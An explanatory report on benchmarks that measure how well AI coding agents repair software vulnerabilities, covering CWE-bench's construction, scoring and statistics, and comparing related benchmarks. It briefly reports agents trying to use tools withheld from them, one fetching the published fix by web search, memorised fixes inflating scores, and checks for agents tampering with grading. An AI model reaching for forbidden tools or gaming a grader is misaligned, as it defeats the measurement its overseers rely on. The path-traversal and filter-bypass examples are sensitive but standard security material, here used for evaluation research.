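# Vulnerability repair benchmarks for frontier AI models, and what their scores say about offensive risk

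## Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches: the terms and the two kinds of test

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. A vulnerability repair benchmark measures how often an AI model can remove such a flaw and leave the software working. It consists of a collection of programs with these flaws and an automatic check. The main example is CWE-bench, which the company Collinear AI (2026) launched on 2 September 2026 and enlarged that November.

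Most earlier security tests of AI models measured attack rather than repair, and governments and AI developers are interested in those scores. In *CVE-Bench*, a talk on one of the attack benchmarks, Kang names the US and UK AI safety institutes, OpenAI and Anthropic among the partners who received the benchmark. Repair scores will probably reach the same readers, and some of them will want to use the scores to judge how dangerous a model is.

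### One vulnerability from start to finish

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a file server to explain the defender's problem. The server shares the folder `/srv/shared`, and three request handlers (pieces of code that each answer one type of request) work on its files: one sends downloads, one makes previews and one packs files into an archive. The vulnerability enters when a programmer writes a handler that takes the file name from a visitor's request, appends it to `/srv/shared/` and opens the resulting path without checking it. Operating systems read `../` as "one folder up", so a visitor who asks for `../../etc/passwd` gets a system file outside the shared folder. This is called path traversal. The programmer then copies the same lines into the other two handlers, so all three are vulnerable.

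Such flaws also appear in old, heavily used software. Launchpad's *CVE 2021-41773* traces one in the Apache HTTP Server to a change in how version 2.4.49 tidied up paths.

Next, someone finds the vulnerability. In *CVE-Bench*, Wang, Liu and Xiao (2025) distinguish black-box testers, who can only use the running program and so report how to attack it, from white-box testers, who read the source code and can name the faulty file and function. Testers can automate part of the search by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for one that makes it misbehave. They often combine fuzzing with a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler adds to the program. These checks stop the program and produce a report when, for instance, it reads memory outside its bounds. A memory sanitizer would not detect the file server's flaw, because opening the wrong file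 involves no invalid memory access.

Static analysis suits the file server better. A tool reads the code without running it and traces where a visitor's input can end up. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) combined a language model with CodeQL, an existing static analysis tool, and detected 55 of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, while CodeQL alone detected 27. IRIS's average false discovery rate was about 85%, so someone still had to sort through many false alarms.

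The finder then reproduces the vulnerability with a proof of concept (PoC), an input or program that triggers it. For the file server, one request for `../../etc/passwd` is enough. Other cases take more work. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, spent 5 to 24 person-hours on each web vulnerability to set up the application and get an attack working. Many PoCs only crash the program. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain something for the attacker. MITRE's *CWE-22*, the standard description of path traversal, lists possible gains: an attacker who reads a password file can start guessing passwords, and one who can overwrite a program file may get to run code. For the file server, the PoC and the exploit are almost the same request, but with a memory error, it can take a lot of work to get from a crash to a working attack.

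Repair usually starts in private. According to Gatti Pinheiro (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, the researcher normally writes an advisory explaining the flaw and how an attacker could use it, coordinates with the maintainers, and publishes the advisory once the fix is out.

The fix is easy to get wrong. A hurried maintainer might delete `../` from the requested name, and MITRE gives an example of such a filter that deletes only the first `../`. The PoC then fails, because `../../etc/passwd` becomes `../etc/passwd`, which doesn't reach the password file. But an attacker can get past the filter by adding one more `../`. Deleting every `../` in a single pass doesn't work either, because `.../...//` becomes `../` after the filter runs. A sounder repair works out the full path first and refuses anything outside the folder, in all three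 handlers. Before release, the maintainers run regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. Some also add a test for the flaw (a developer's test), though Gatti Pinheiro found that many fixes come with none.

The patch protects nobody until the server's operators install it. Apache's flaw went through these stages within weeks. MITRE's *CVE-2021-41773* lists a public notice dated 5 October 2021 and notes that attackers were using the flaw. Red Hat (2021) recorded on 7 October that the fix in version 2.4.50 was incomplete, and the full repair came in 2.4.51. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-42013* reproduces an entry from the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The entry gives 17 November as the deadline for installing the update and notes use in ransomware.

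Vulnerability discovery has recently far outpaced repair. Gatti Pinheiro cites figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its scan of open-source software found 1,596 vulnerabilities, of which 97 had a patch by 22 May 2026.

### CVE, CWE and the OWASP Top 10

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a CVE ID as a unique identifier for a specific vulnerability. In everyday speech, "a CVE" means the flaw itself, as OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* notes. For example, Apache's path traversal flaw is CVE-2021-41773, and the flaw that remained after the first fix has a separate ID, CVE-2021-42013.

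A CWE is a type of weakness in the catalogue maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. Path traversal, for example, is CWE-22 in any product. CyStack's *CWE-22*, a page in a security company's database, reports 2,048 vulnerabilities of that type. A benchmark built from CVEs contains individual published flaws, usually with a published fix that a model may have seen in training. The number of CWEs in a benchmark gives an idea of how many types of flaw its tasks cover.

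The OWASP Top 10 is a coarser grouping from an organisation that works on web application security. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) sorts 248 of the 968 CWEs then in MITRE's catalogue into ten categories. OWASP took eight categories from test data on real applications and two from a survey of practitioners, who vote for risks that automated testing tends to miss. CyStack files path traversal under Broken Access Control, which ranks first. A benchmark can cover all ten categories and still leave out most types of weakness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that most memory errors fall outside all ten categories.

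### Grading an attack and grading a repair

Both kinds of benchmark test agents, which are models that work through tools. The harness is the software that gives an agent its tools, limits and instructions, so a score depends on both the model and the harness. Gatti Pinheiro's harness, for example, lets the agent list, read, search and edit files and run Python tests, for at most 20 turns. He left out a command line because an agent could use it to look for the published fix. Poolside's model laguna-m.1 tried to call a command-line tool anyway in 13 of its 60 runs, sometimes repeating the failed call for several turns in a row.

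In an attack benchmark, the agent must reach a set goal by attacking a vulnerable program in an isolated environment. The best-known format is capture the flag, where the goal is to obtain a secret string that only a successful attacker can read. Zhu and colleagues use 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications and count any of eight outcomes as success, including taking the site offline and logging in as the administrator. The file server's flaw would come under "file access", where the agent sends the name and contents of the stolen file to a set address and a grading program checks them.

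Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call success of this sort "self-certifying", and in principle they are right, because a single input that gets past the defences proves that such an input exists. But someone still has to write the grader, and graders have bugs. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents for cybersecurity, reports that auditors found faults in the original evaluation design of Zhu and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark's maintainers corrected them, and a later version also replaced arbitrary file upload with remote code execution as a winning outcome. Kang says that in some agent benchmarks more than half of the tasks contain errors.

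Repair involves a claim about every input. No request, however odd, may reach a file outside the folder, and every ordinary request must still get its file. No finite set of tests can establish that for a real server, so a blocked exploit is weak evidence by itself. Suppose the PoC is the request for `../../etc/passwd`, sent to the download handler. All four of these patches block it:

| Patch | Other attacks | Ordinary use |
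|---|---|---|
| Delete the first `../` from the name | One extra `../` gets through | Works |
| Check the full path, in the download handler only | Previews and archives remain open | Works |
| Switch downloads off | Previews and archives remain open | No downloads |
| Check the full path in every handler | Blocked | Works |

Only the last is a repair. The verifier, the automatic check that decides whether a patch passes, must distinguish it from the other three. This requires attacks beyond the PoC that target every handler, as well as tests of normal use.

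Models do produce patches like the first two in the table. One of Gatti Pinheiro's tasks concerned JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, where a check against forged requests had exemptions that were too broad. The model gpt-5.4-mini opened the right file and passed every regression test, but it tightened the wrong exemption and left the vulnerable path open. Only a security test hidden from the agent caught the mistake. Another model, gpt-5.4-nano, damaged existing behaviour in 8 of its 60 runs.

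A verifier can also be too strict. Gatti Pinheiro discovered after publication that five of his security tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the maintainers' own, and correcting the tests raised each model's solve rate by 3 to 7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues wrote their tests to follow the known route of attack for each CVE, and count a vulnerability as repaired when the patch applies and the test passes. A pass is good evidence that the patch blocks the known route, but much weaker evidence that it blocks variants. Readers have to trust the verifier behind a repair score much more than the grader behind an attack score, because a repair produces no captured file that could settle a dispute.

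### Five benchmarks with similar names

Three separate groups have called a benchmark CVE-Bench, and two others differ from each other by a suffix.

- **CWE-bench** (Collinear AI, 2026) measures repair. Its authors put new flaws into real open-source code, and the agent gets no description of them.
- **CVE-Bench of Zhu and colleagues** (2025) measures exploitation, on 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. The best result at publication was about 13%; *CyberEvolver* lists 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.
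- **CVE-Bench of Wang and colleagues** (2025) measures repair, on 509 CVEs in Python, Java, JavaScript and PHP. The best agent they tested repaired 21%.
- **CVE-Bench of Gatti Pinheiro** (2026) measures repair, on 20 CVEs in Python projects. The best of five models solved 50% of its runs.
- **CWE-Bench-Java** is the set of 120 vulnerabilities that Li and colleagues assembled for IRIS. It measures detection, so nobody has to write a patch or an attack. The project's code page, *IRIS*, records another 93 CVEs added in August 2025, and *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) uses the set to compare detection tools.

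A headline such as "90% on CVE-Bench" can therefore refer to breaking into websites or to mending Python libraries.

### Uplift, dual use and the question of risk

Offensive uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the tools already available. Those tools include sqlmap, a program that automates attacks on databases, and the working traversal strings that MITRE publishes. A model therefore adds almost nothing by reproducing one of those strings, but it may add a lot if it can read an unfamiliar server's code and find the one unguarded handler.

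A capability is dual use if it serves both defenders and attackers. To repair the file server, an agent has to find every handler that builds a path from a visitor's input, and knowing where those handlers are would also help an attacker.

A repair score can't stand in for a measurement of risk. The best argument for using it that way is that defenders and attackers both have to find the flaw. After that, the defender needs a patch that holds in every handler and keeps the downloads running, while the attacker needs only one request that works, so a model could be good at one job and poor at the other. A repair score also lacks the baseline needed to measure uplift, because repair benchmarks don't measure what attackers manage without the model.

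## How CWE-bench is built, run and scored

CWE-bench has had two versions. The September 2026 version had 100 tasks, all private. *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) announced a larger version on 3 November, and a paper by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, dated 10 November, describes it in detail. The larger version has 250 tasks covering 185 CWEs and eight programming languages. 100 of the tasks are public, and the other 150 are kept private so that models cannot have trained on them.

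### From a repository to a task

Collinear AI described one of the September tasks at the launch. It concerns access tokens, the strings an app presents in place of a password once a user has logged in. Software has to be able to revoke a token, for example after a theft, so that it stops working. The project's revocation code had publicly documented flaws, and the task added another path through the code with the same weakness. Three of the four leading agents scored zero because they repaired the documented paths but missed the new one.

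All the November tasks start from an open-source repository with a real CVE. The authors inject new vulnerabilities into it, so remembering the published fix is not enough, and they check that every CWE-bench verifier rejects the project's published patch. Remembered fixes are a practical problem for security tests. In *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, the security company Endor Labs removed 63 solutions from its results because the model had recalled the published fix from training.

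The authors then write exploits that trigger the injected vulnerabilities, tests of the software's normal behaviour, and their own solution, called the reference patch. They accept a task only if the reference patch passes every check and the unrepaired repository fails. This guarantees that at least one solution exists, but not that a different, equally good patch would pass.

The agent receives the repository and an audit instruction that describes the system and its threat model (who might attack it, by what route, and what needs protecting). For the file server in the previous section, the instruction might explain that strangers can send requests and that the operator's other files are private. The instruction leaves out the type of weakness, its location and the number of vulnerable places. A reviewer checks that the instruction reads like a real request and that an agent could infer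 from it everything the verifier tests for.

### One attempt and its score

Each attempt runs in an isolated container that can reach only the model's API, which the harness uses to exchange text with the model. The agent has one hour to read code, run commands and edit files. It has no internet access, so it can't look up published fixes online. In a Northwestern University study that Help Net Security covered in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026), one agent with web search fetched the published fix within its first four tool calls.

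Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write the task down as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. The state s_t at step t consists of the repository, the instruction and the history of everything the agent has done so far. Each action changes the state, except that an attempt to reach the internet leaves the repository as it was. When the agent submits its work or runs out of time, at step T, it gets the reward

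R(s_T) = S(s_T) × F(s_T)

S is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits for the target vulnerabilities and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if all the functionality tests still pass and 0 otherwise. Both checks are deterministic, so the same final code always gets the same reward. An agent that runs out of time can still pass if its repairs are already complete.

Because S and F are multiplied, an agent gets zero if it does nothing or shuts the software down. If they were averaged, an agent could get half marks either way, since untouched software still works and nobody can attack a server that is off.

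A product also gives no credit for partial repairs. An agent that fixes two of the file server's three handlers gets the same zero as one that fixes none. An agent that finds and repairs each handler 90% of the time, independently of the others, would repair all three only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. An agent that scores 67% may therefore miss far fewer than a third of the vulnerable places.

### How judges and reviewers shaped the verifiers

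While they were building the verifiers, the authors used panels of agentic judges, which are AI agents that inspect other agents' patches. Each judge gets the instruction, the reference patch, a description of the injected vulnerability and an account of what a correct fix must do. It works in its own copy of the patched repository, where it can read the code, build the project and run the verifier. It accepts a patch only if all five of these hold:

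- The patch closes the target vulnerability.
- Ordinary use still works.
- The patch also blocks variants of the attack that the verifier doesn't try.
- The agent repaired the software and didn't tamper with the grading.
- The project builds and runs.

Where the panel and the verifier disagreed, a person reviewed the attempt. Some verifiers were too strict. For example, a check might look for a function that exists only in the reference patch, and so fail a patch that does the same job elsewhere in the code. Such checks were replaced with tests of behaviour. Other verifiers accepted incomplete repairs, so further attacks were added to catch them. If a judge had objected to something that affected neither security nor functionality, the verifier's verdict stood. The published scores come from the verifier alone.

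This procedure is sensible, and it goes further than the single test per vulnerability that some benchmarks rely on. However, the judges can see the verifier's result before they decide, which may make them more likely to agree with it, and the review isn't triggered when they make the same mistake as the verifier. People did check every task against a list of requirements, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't report how often the verifiers were wrong before or after the review. Gatti Pinheiro found faulty tests in his much smaller benchmark, so it would be surprising if 250 verifiers had no errors left.

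### The November results

The evaluation covered eleven models, each run in a coding harness at high reasoning effort, which lets the model work through more text before it acts. Each agent made four independent attempts at every task, for a total of 1,000. At the average costs in the table below, the full evaluation cost about $19,600 in API fees.

The results use Pass@1, the average share of single attempts that pass, and Pass@4, the share of tasks the agent passes at least once in four attempts.

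| Model | Harness | pass@1 (%) | pass@4 (%) | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 67.1 | 79.2 | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | OpenCode | 66.1 | 78.8 | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Antigravity | 65.0 | 77.2 | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 64.2 | 72.8 | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 57.6 | 73.6 | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | OpenCode | 54.7 | 71.2 | $2.97 |
| Hy4 Preview | OpenCode | 47.3 | 64.4 | $0.43 |
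| Mistral Large 4 | OpenCode | 45.6 | 60.4 | $0.37 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 45.4 | 64.8 | $2.06 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 45.3 | 64.0 | $0.96 |
| GLM 5.3 | OpenCode | 42.0 | 63.6 | $0.58 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first on both measures. Of the 250 tasks, 230 were solved by at least one agent and 20 by none. Those 20 may be hard, or some of their verifiers may reject valid repairs. The reference patches show that the tasks have a solution, but they don't show which explanation is right.

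The public and held-out tasks seem about equally difficult. The eleven agents average 55.0% pass@1 on the public set and 54.3% on the held-out set. Hy4 Preview scored 7.8 points higher on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 6.3 points lower, but gaps of that size can easily arise by chance with 100 tasks in one set and 150 in the other. The comparison will become more useful as the public tasks age. If a later model does much better on the public set than on the held-out set, its developer has probably trained it on the public tasks, deliberately or not.

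### What retries add

Two agents with similar pass@1 can gain very different amounts from extra attempts. The counts for three of them show why:

| Model | Passed all four attempts | Passed one to three | Passed none | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 44 | 68 | 182/250 = 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 132 | 66 | 52 | 198/250 = 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92 | 92 | 66 | 184/250 = 73.6% |

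Pass@1 can be broken down using the same counts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 642 of its 1,000 attempts. Of these, 552 came from the 138 tasks it solved on all four attempts, and the other 90 came from the 44 mixed tasks, about two passes each. Opus 5.5 passed 671 attempts, 528 from tasks it always solved and 143 from mixed ones. Astra is more consistent, but it has fewer tasks on which another try might help.

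Opus 5.5 succeeds on 67.1% of attempts, and on 79.2% of tasks it succeeds at least once in four attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success whatever the task, the second figure would be 98.8% (1 − 0.329⁴). It is lower because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

API refusals, rather than a lack of skill, are one possible reason for Astra's pattern. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count an attempt as failed when the model's API declines the request, for instance because a safety filter blocks it. If a filter always blocked the same tasks, they would appear in the "passed none" column. The paper doesn't report how many requests were refused, so it's unclear whether refusals explain any of the 68.

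Pass@4 also overstates how well an agent would do in practice, because the benchmark has a verifier to pick out the one good patch in four. A company auditing its own code usually has no such verifier, since it doesn't yet know what the vulnerability is. If it has to accept the first patch the agent offers, pass@1 is the better guide.

### How firm the ranking is

The 250 tasks are a sample of those CWE-bench could have included, and a different 250 would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of those differences. For an agent with pass@1 of p on n tasks, it is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). For Opus 5.5, that gives √(0.671 × 0.329/250) ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 points. The formula assumes that an agent either always passes or always fails a given task. Because Opus 5.5 has 66 mixed tasks, its true standard error is nearer 2.6 points.

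Opus 5.5's score, plus or minus two standard errors, ranges from about 62% to 72%. The next three agents scored 66.1%, 65.0% and 64.2%, well inside that range. The evidence for the order of the top four is therefore weak, although all four are clearly ahead of the agents in the 40s. Running more attempts per task would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the choice of tasks. CWE-bench would need about 1,000 tasks to halve the standard error.

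Comparing ranges like this does throw away useful information, however. All the agents faced the same tasks, so an unlucky draw of hard tasks would have lowered everyone's score together. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by taking the difference between two agents on each task. In symbols, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. A higher covariance makes the comparison more precise.

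The published counts allow a paired comparison of the pass@4 scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. Both agents passed 165 of the tasks at least once and failed every attempt at another 35, so those 200 tasks don't help determine which agent is better. Of the other 50, Opus 5.5 passed 33 and Astra passed 17. If the agents were equally good, each of the 50 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17 would occur about 3% of the time. This is McNemar's test, the usual method for paired yes-or-no results. An unpaired comparison would have missed the difference, because its standard error on the 6.4-point gap is 3.8 points, compared with 2.8 points when the results are paired.

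That is fairly good evidence that Opus 5.5 can solve more of these tasks than Astra when both get four tries. It would be stronger if someone had chosen the pair in advance, because searching all six pairs among the top four for a difference makes finding one by luck more likely. A strict correction for six comparisons would require a probability below 0.8%, which this result doesn't meet.

For pass@1, the gap between the same two agents is only 2.9 points. If pairing helps about as much there, the gap is roughly one standard error, which is no real evidence that either agent is better. An exact calculation needs each agent's score on each task. All 4,400 attempts on the 100 public tasks are available, so anyone can do the calculation for those tasks, but with so few, only large differences would show up.

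### How difficult the tasks are

The paper also fits a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. The chance that agent m passes task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m − b_j))

where θ_m is the agent's ability and b_j is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%, and it rises as ability exceeds difficulty.

The model ranks the agents in the same order as pass@1 because every agent made the same number of attempts at every task, but it shows more clearly how far apart they are. The ability estimates of the top four agents have overlapping ranges, which fits with the sampling error worked out above. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7 form a middle tier, and the other five agents form a lower one. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chances of success for the top, middle and lower tiers are 77%, 61% and 42%.

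At these percentages, the top tier's odds of success are about 4.6 times the lower tier's (77:23 against 42:58). The model applies the same ratio to every task, so on a harder task where the top tier has a 50% chance of success, the lower tier would have about 18%.

The model estimates that the strongest agent would solve 66 of the 250 tasks less than half the time. Refitting the model to resampled data gave between 48 and 78 such tasks. The benchmark can therefore still separate better agents from today's, although the 20 tasks that no agent solved are among the hardest, and some of them may have faulty verifiers.

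The model describes each agent with a single number. If one agent is good at cryptography and another at login sessions, the model can't represent that, and its predictions for particular tasks will be inaccurate.

### Differences by cost, language and type of weakness

Cost varies far more than the scores do. Opus 5.5 costs $1.85 per attempt, nearly 50 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.04, and scores 9.5 points higher in pass@1. Each of the other nine agents costs more and scores lower than at least one of these two. Four attempts with DeepSeek cost about $0.16 and solve 73.6% of the tasks at least once, more than Opus 5.5 solves in a single attempt. But a buyer would still need a way to tell which of the four patches is good, and human review of wrong patches could easily cost more than the API.

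The top-scoring model varies by programming language. Opus 5.5 leads on C and C++ (75.0%), JavaScript and TypeScript (65.3%), and Java (62.5%). Muse Wonder leads on Go (69.0%) and ties with Astra on Python (58.6%).

CWE-bench also sorts its tasks into ten classes of weakness. It uses its own classes because 71 of its 185 CWEs fall outside the OWASP Top 10. The hardest class covers trust boundaries and request handling, such as a server that acts on a request without checking where it came from. The best agents reach 58.3% there and the average agent 44.7%. Authentication and sessions is the next hardest, at 59.8% and 46.5%. Astra does best on two of the easiest classes, with 79.5% on cryptography and secrets and 77.8% on supply chain and data integrity.

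Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that no single agent is best in every class. Opus 5.5 and Astra lead three each, Gemini 4 Argon leads two, Muse Wonder leads one, and Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tie on the tenth. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because each class contains only 17 to 40 tasks and the standard error of a score within one class can be as high as 12 points. Four equally good agents would also lead two or three classes each by chance. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for choosing among the top four, even for a company that mainly worries about login flaws.

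There is better evidence that the agents solve different tasks. Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each solved between 193 and 198 tasks, but they had only 159 in common and together solved 226. The paper suggests combining several agents for this reason. Part of the gain comes from making twelve attempts per task instead of four, and the paper doesn't test what one agent would achieve with twelve. The other eight agents, with 32 more attempts per task between them, added only four tasks.

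The security firm Echo found even less overlap when it asked three models to look for vulnerabilities in the same three software packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. Of the 121 potential issues, 100 were reported by only one model, and one was reported by all three. Each model ran only once, though, and many of the issues may be false alarms.

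### Why 47% and 67% don't measure progress

The best result in September was 47% pass@1, by Anthropic's Fable 5, and the best in November was 67.1%. These figures don't support a claim of a 20-point gain in two months.

CWE-bench grew from 100 tasks covering 54 types of weakness in September to 250 tasks covering 185 types in November. The subtitle of Gonzalez's announcement lists "quality" next to "coverage", so the November version may also have revised verifiers. If some verifiers had been rejecting valid repairs and were corrected, scores would go up without any model improving.

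The models and their settings also changed. Fable 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Collinear AI named in September, do not appear in the November table. Fable 5 got its 47% at maximum reasoning effort, while the November agents ran at high effort.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap, because the September score has a standard error of only about 5 points. But better models, easier tasks and fairer verifiers would all raise the score, and nobody can separate their effects with the published numbers. Separating them would require running Fable 5 on the November tasks under the November settings. Anyone with access to the model could start with the 100 November tasks that are public.

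The share of unsolved tasks has the same problem. It fell from 18% (18 of 100) to 8% (20 of 250), but it also depends on how many agents took part and how often each one tried.

### Limits of the score

The authors wrote the vulnerabilities themselves and chose where to put them. A flaw added on purpose may be easier or harder to spot than one left by accident, and the paper doesn't compare the two.

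Each task also targets a single CWE, while real software can have several unrelated flaws at once. With 250 tasks for 185 CWEs, at least 120 of them have just one task, so the benchmark can't measure how well an agent handles a particular type of flaw, such as path traversal.

CWE-bench's coverage of the CWE list is broad compared with other repair benchmarks but still partial. Version 5.0 of the list, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October, has 956 active weaknesses by the paper's count. CWE-bench covers 183 of them, or 19%. (MITRE has deprecated the other two of the benchmark's 185 weaknesses.) Some of the gap is unavoidable, because no exploit can test for the list's 115 code-quality weaknesses, such as dead code. Another 102 concern hardware design. CWE-bench has no tasks for those yet, but the authors think it could add some, with simulations in place of exploits.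 Among the 694 weaknesses that fit the ten classes, coverage is 26%. It ranges from 50% for injection flaws to 16% for access control, the class that includes path traversal.

A rare weakness counts as much as a common one in these percentages. The headline score is an average over the tasks chosen and written for CWE-bench, and it doesn't estimate the share of vulnerabilities in everyday software that an agent would repair.

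The scoring also doesn't count false alarms, because every repository contains a vulnerability and the verifier accepts needless changes as long as the tests pass. An agent that rewrites twenty harmless functions before fixing the real flaw gets full marks, but a maintainer reviewing the patch would find it much less acceptable.

The results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, either. Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Astra each ran in a different harness, the other eight models shared OpenCode, and no model ran in two. A harness can have a large effect. In the Northwestern study, according to Help Net Security, telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success on C and C++ bugs by 20 points, as much as the gap between first and seventh place in the November table. Muse Wonder came second using OpenCode, so a model can score high in that harness,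 but other models might do better in a different one.

Refusals lower the score in a similar way, because an agent that could repair a flaw but declines to try is scored the same as one that can't. This is reasonable for measuring how useful the product is to a defender, but it understates what the model can do, which matters for any estimate of risk.

Collinear AI, which publishes CWE-bench, has a commercial interest in it. The company sells evaluations, training environments and training data to developers of frontier models, some of whom may be on its leaderboard. It benefits if they treat CWE-bench as a target and pay for help in reaching it. There is no sign that this has distorted the results. Outsiders can check much of the work using the released verifiers, reference patches, recorded attempts and a script that recomputes the public scores, but they must rely on the company for the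 results on the 150 held-out tasks.

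## Choosing the vulnerabilities and what the agent may see

CWE-bench puts new flaws into real code and gives the agent almost no information about them. Other repair benchmarks use old flaws, or new flaws in invented software, and some give the agent the exact lines to change. A score is hard to interpret without knowing where the vulnerabilities came from and what the agent knew about them.

### Published vulnerabilities

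Most repair benchmarks use public CVEs, because each one describes a real flaw and usually comes with the maintainers' fix. Turning a CVE into a task that a computer can grade takes much more work, and researchers discard most candidates in the process. For *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) chose 65 common CWEs that apply to Go, JavaScript and Python, and collected 1,000 CVEs from 2015 to 2025. Maintainers often mix a security fix with unrelated changes, so four researchers cut each fix down to the lines that remove the vulnerability. Eight senior reviewers then revised 103 of the trimmed fixes.

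Only 230 of the 1,000 CVEs have a working test. The team found public PoCs for 442 and got 192 of them to run, allowing two hours for each. For the other 558, they allowed two hours to write a PoC from scratch and succeeded with 38. PatchEval's executable tasks therefore leave out most flaws that take long to reproduce, which may well be harder to repair too.

Models and agents would also score higher on a benchmark with more small fixes. Across the 13 that Wei and colleagues tested, the average repair rate was 32.5% when the reference fix changed one to five lines and 7.7% when it changed more than 20.

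Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used stricter filters for *Vul4Py*. They searched OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, for Python entries that mention a PoC and lead to exactly one fix, which also had to add or change a test. They read each test to confirm that it checks the reported flaw, and kept only tests that fail before the fix and pass afterwards. This left 100 vulnerabilities from 60 projects. The advantage is that repairs are checked with the maintainers' own tests. But projects that don't write tests are missing, and Bui and colleagues think that requiring a PoC favours web frameworks and libraries that load saved data.

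Any model trained after a fix was published may have seen that fix in training. To reduce this problem, LiveCVEBench, which *CVE-Factory* (2026) introduced with 190 tasks in 14 languages, adds new CVEs as they come out. Nearly all the models tested did worse on CVEs published after their own release, which would be consistent with having memorised older fixes. However, *CVE-Factory* also reports that the mix of vulnerabilities changes over time, so the newer ones may be harder. Because of the constant updates, scores from different months cover different tasks, and a fair comparison requires running the older models again.

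### Flaws found by fuzzing

Fuzzing with a sanitizer produces a crashing input and an error report for each flaw, so benchmark builders can collect thousands of cases this way. ARVO, for example, contains about 5,000 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. However, such collections cover a narrow range of flaws, mostly memory errors.

*AgenticRepair* (2026), a paper about a repair agent, gives another reason to avoid CyberGym, a benchmark of this type. CyberGym's inputs enter the software through fuzz targets, small programs written for fuzzing, rather than through an interface that real users have, so attackers may be unable to reach some of the flaws. This matters more for estimating danger than for measuring repair skill, because the faulty code is real either way.

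Automatic collection can also pick up patches that don't fix the vulnerability. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ARVO's recorded fix for a memory overflow in the graphics library Skia. The patch only changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted. The recorded input no longer caused a crash, so the patch passed the usual before-and-after check, but the flaw was still there. Shen and colleagues therefore inspected every reference patch in their own benchmark by hand.

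### Injected flaws and generated software

A benchmark builder can avoid published fixes by creating new flaws. CWE-bench does this in real repositories. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, generate the software as well, using five AI agents:

1. A researcher reads up on a chosen type of weakness.
2. An architect designs an application in which the weakness could plausibly occur.
3. A test strategist plans the attacks and the checks of normal use.
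4. An engineer writes the program, the flaws and the tests.
5. A reviewer inspects the result.

The task must then meet fixed quality criteria. The reference solution must score 100 on the hidden grader. The vulnerable version must pass the functionality tests but score between 15 and 75 on the grader. The grader must also catch every deliberately weakened copy of the reference solution. A task that fails goes back for correction at most ten times before it is discarded.

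This method lets Luo and colleagues choose the size of the program, the number of flaws and the number of attack routes. They built 353 tasks covering 151 CWEs in six languages and tested nine models in two harnesses. The best combination of model and harness solved 28.33% of the tasks. This score isn't comparable with the 67.1% on CWE-bench, because a SecProbe task can contain several flaws, all of which the agent must repair, and because Luo and colleagues set out to make the tasks difficult.

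SecProbe also chooses tasks to suit the agents it is testing. It extends the Rasch model from the previous section with a discrimination value α for each task, which measures how sharply the task separates stronger agents from weaker ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−α(θ − β))

Here θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. One attempt gives α²p(1 − p) units of information about θ. With α = 1, a task the agent has a 50% chance of solving gives 0.25 units, and one it has a 95% chance of solving gives about 0.05. Running very easy or very hard tasks is therefore mostly a waste of money. SecProbe finds a level of ability where there are many agents but few informative tasks, then selects or generates tasks of matching difficulty. Luo and colleagues report that this gave comparable ability estimates with up to 29.5% fewer tasks. The reduction depends on the statistical model being roughly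 right, and raw pass rates can't be compared fairly if agents face different tasks.

The main doubt about generated software is whether success on it carries over to real software, and the pass rates can't show whether it does. A generated program has no users and hasn't accumulated years of changes. Its flaws are also deliberate, which raises the same doubt as with CWE-bench.

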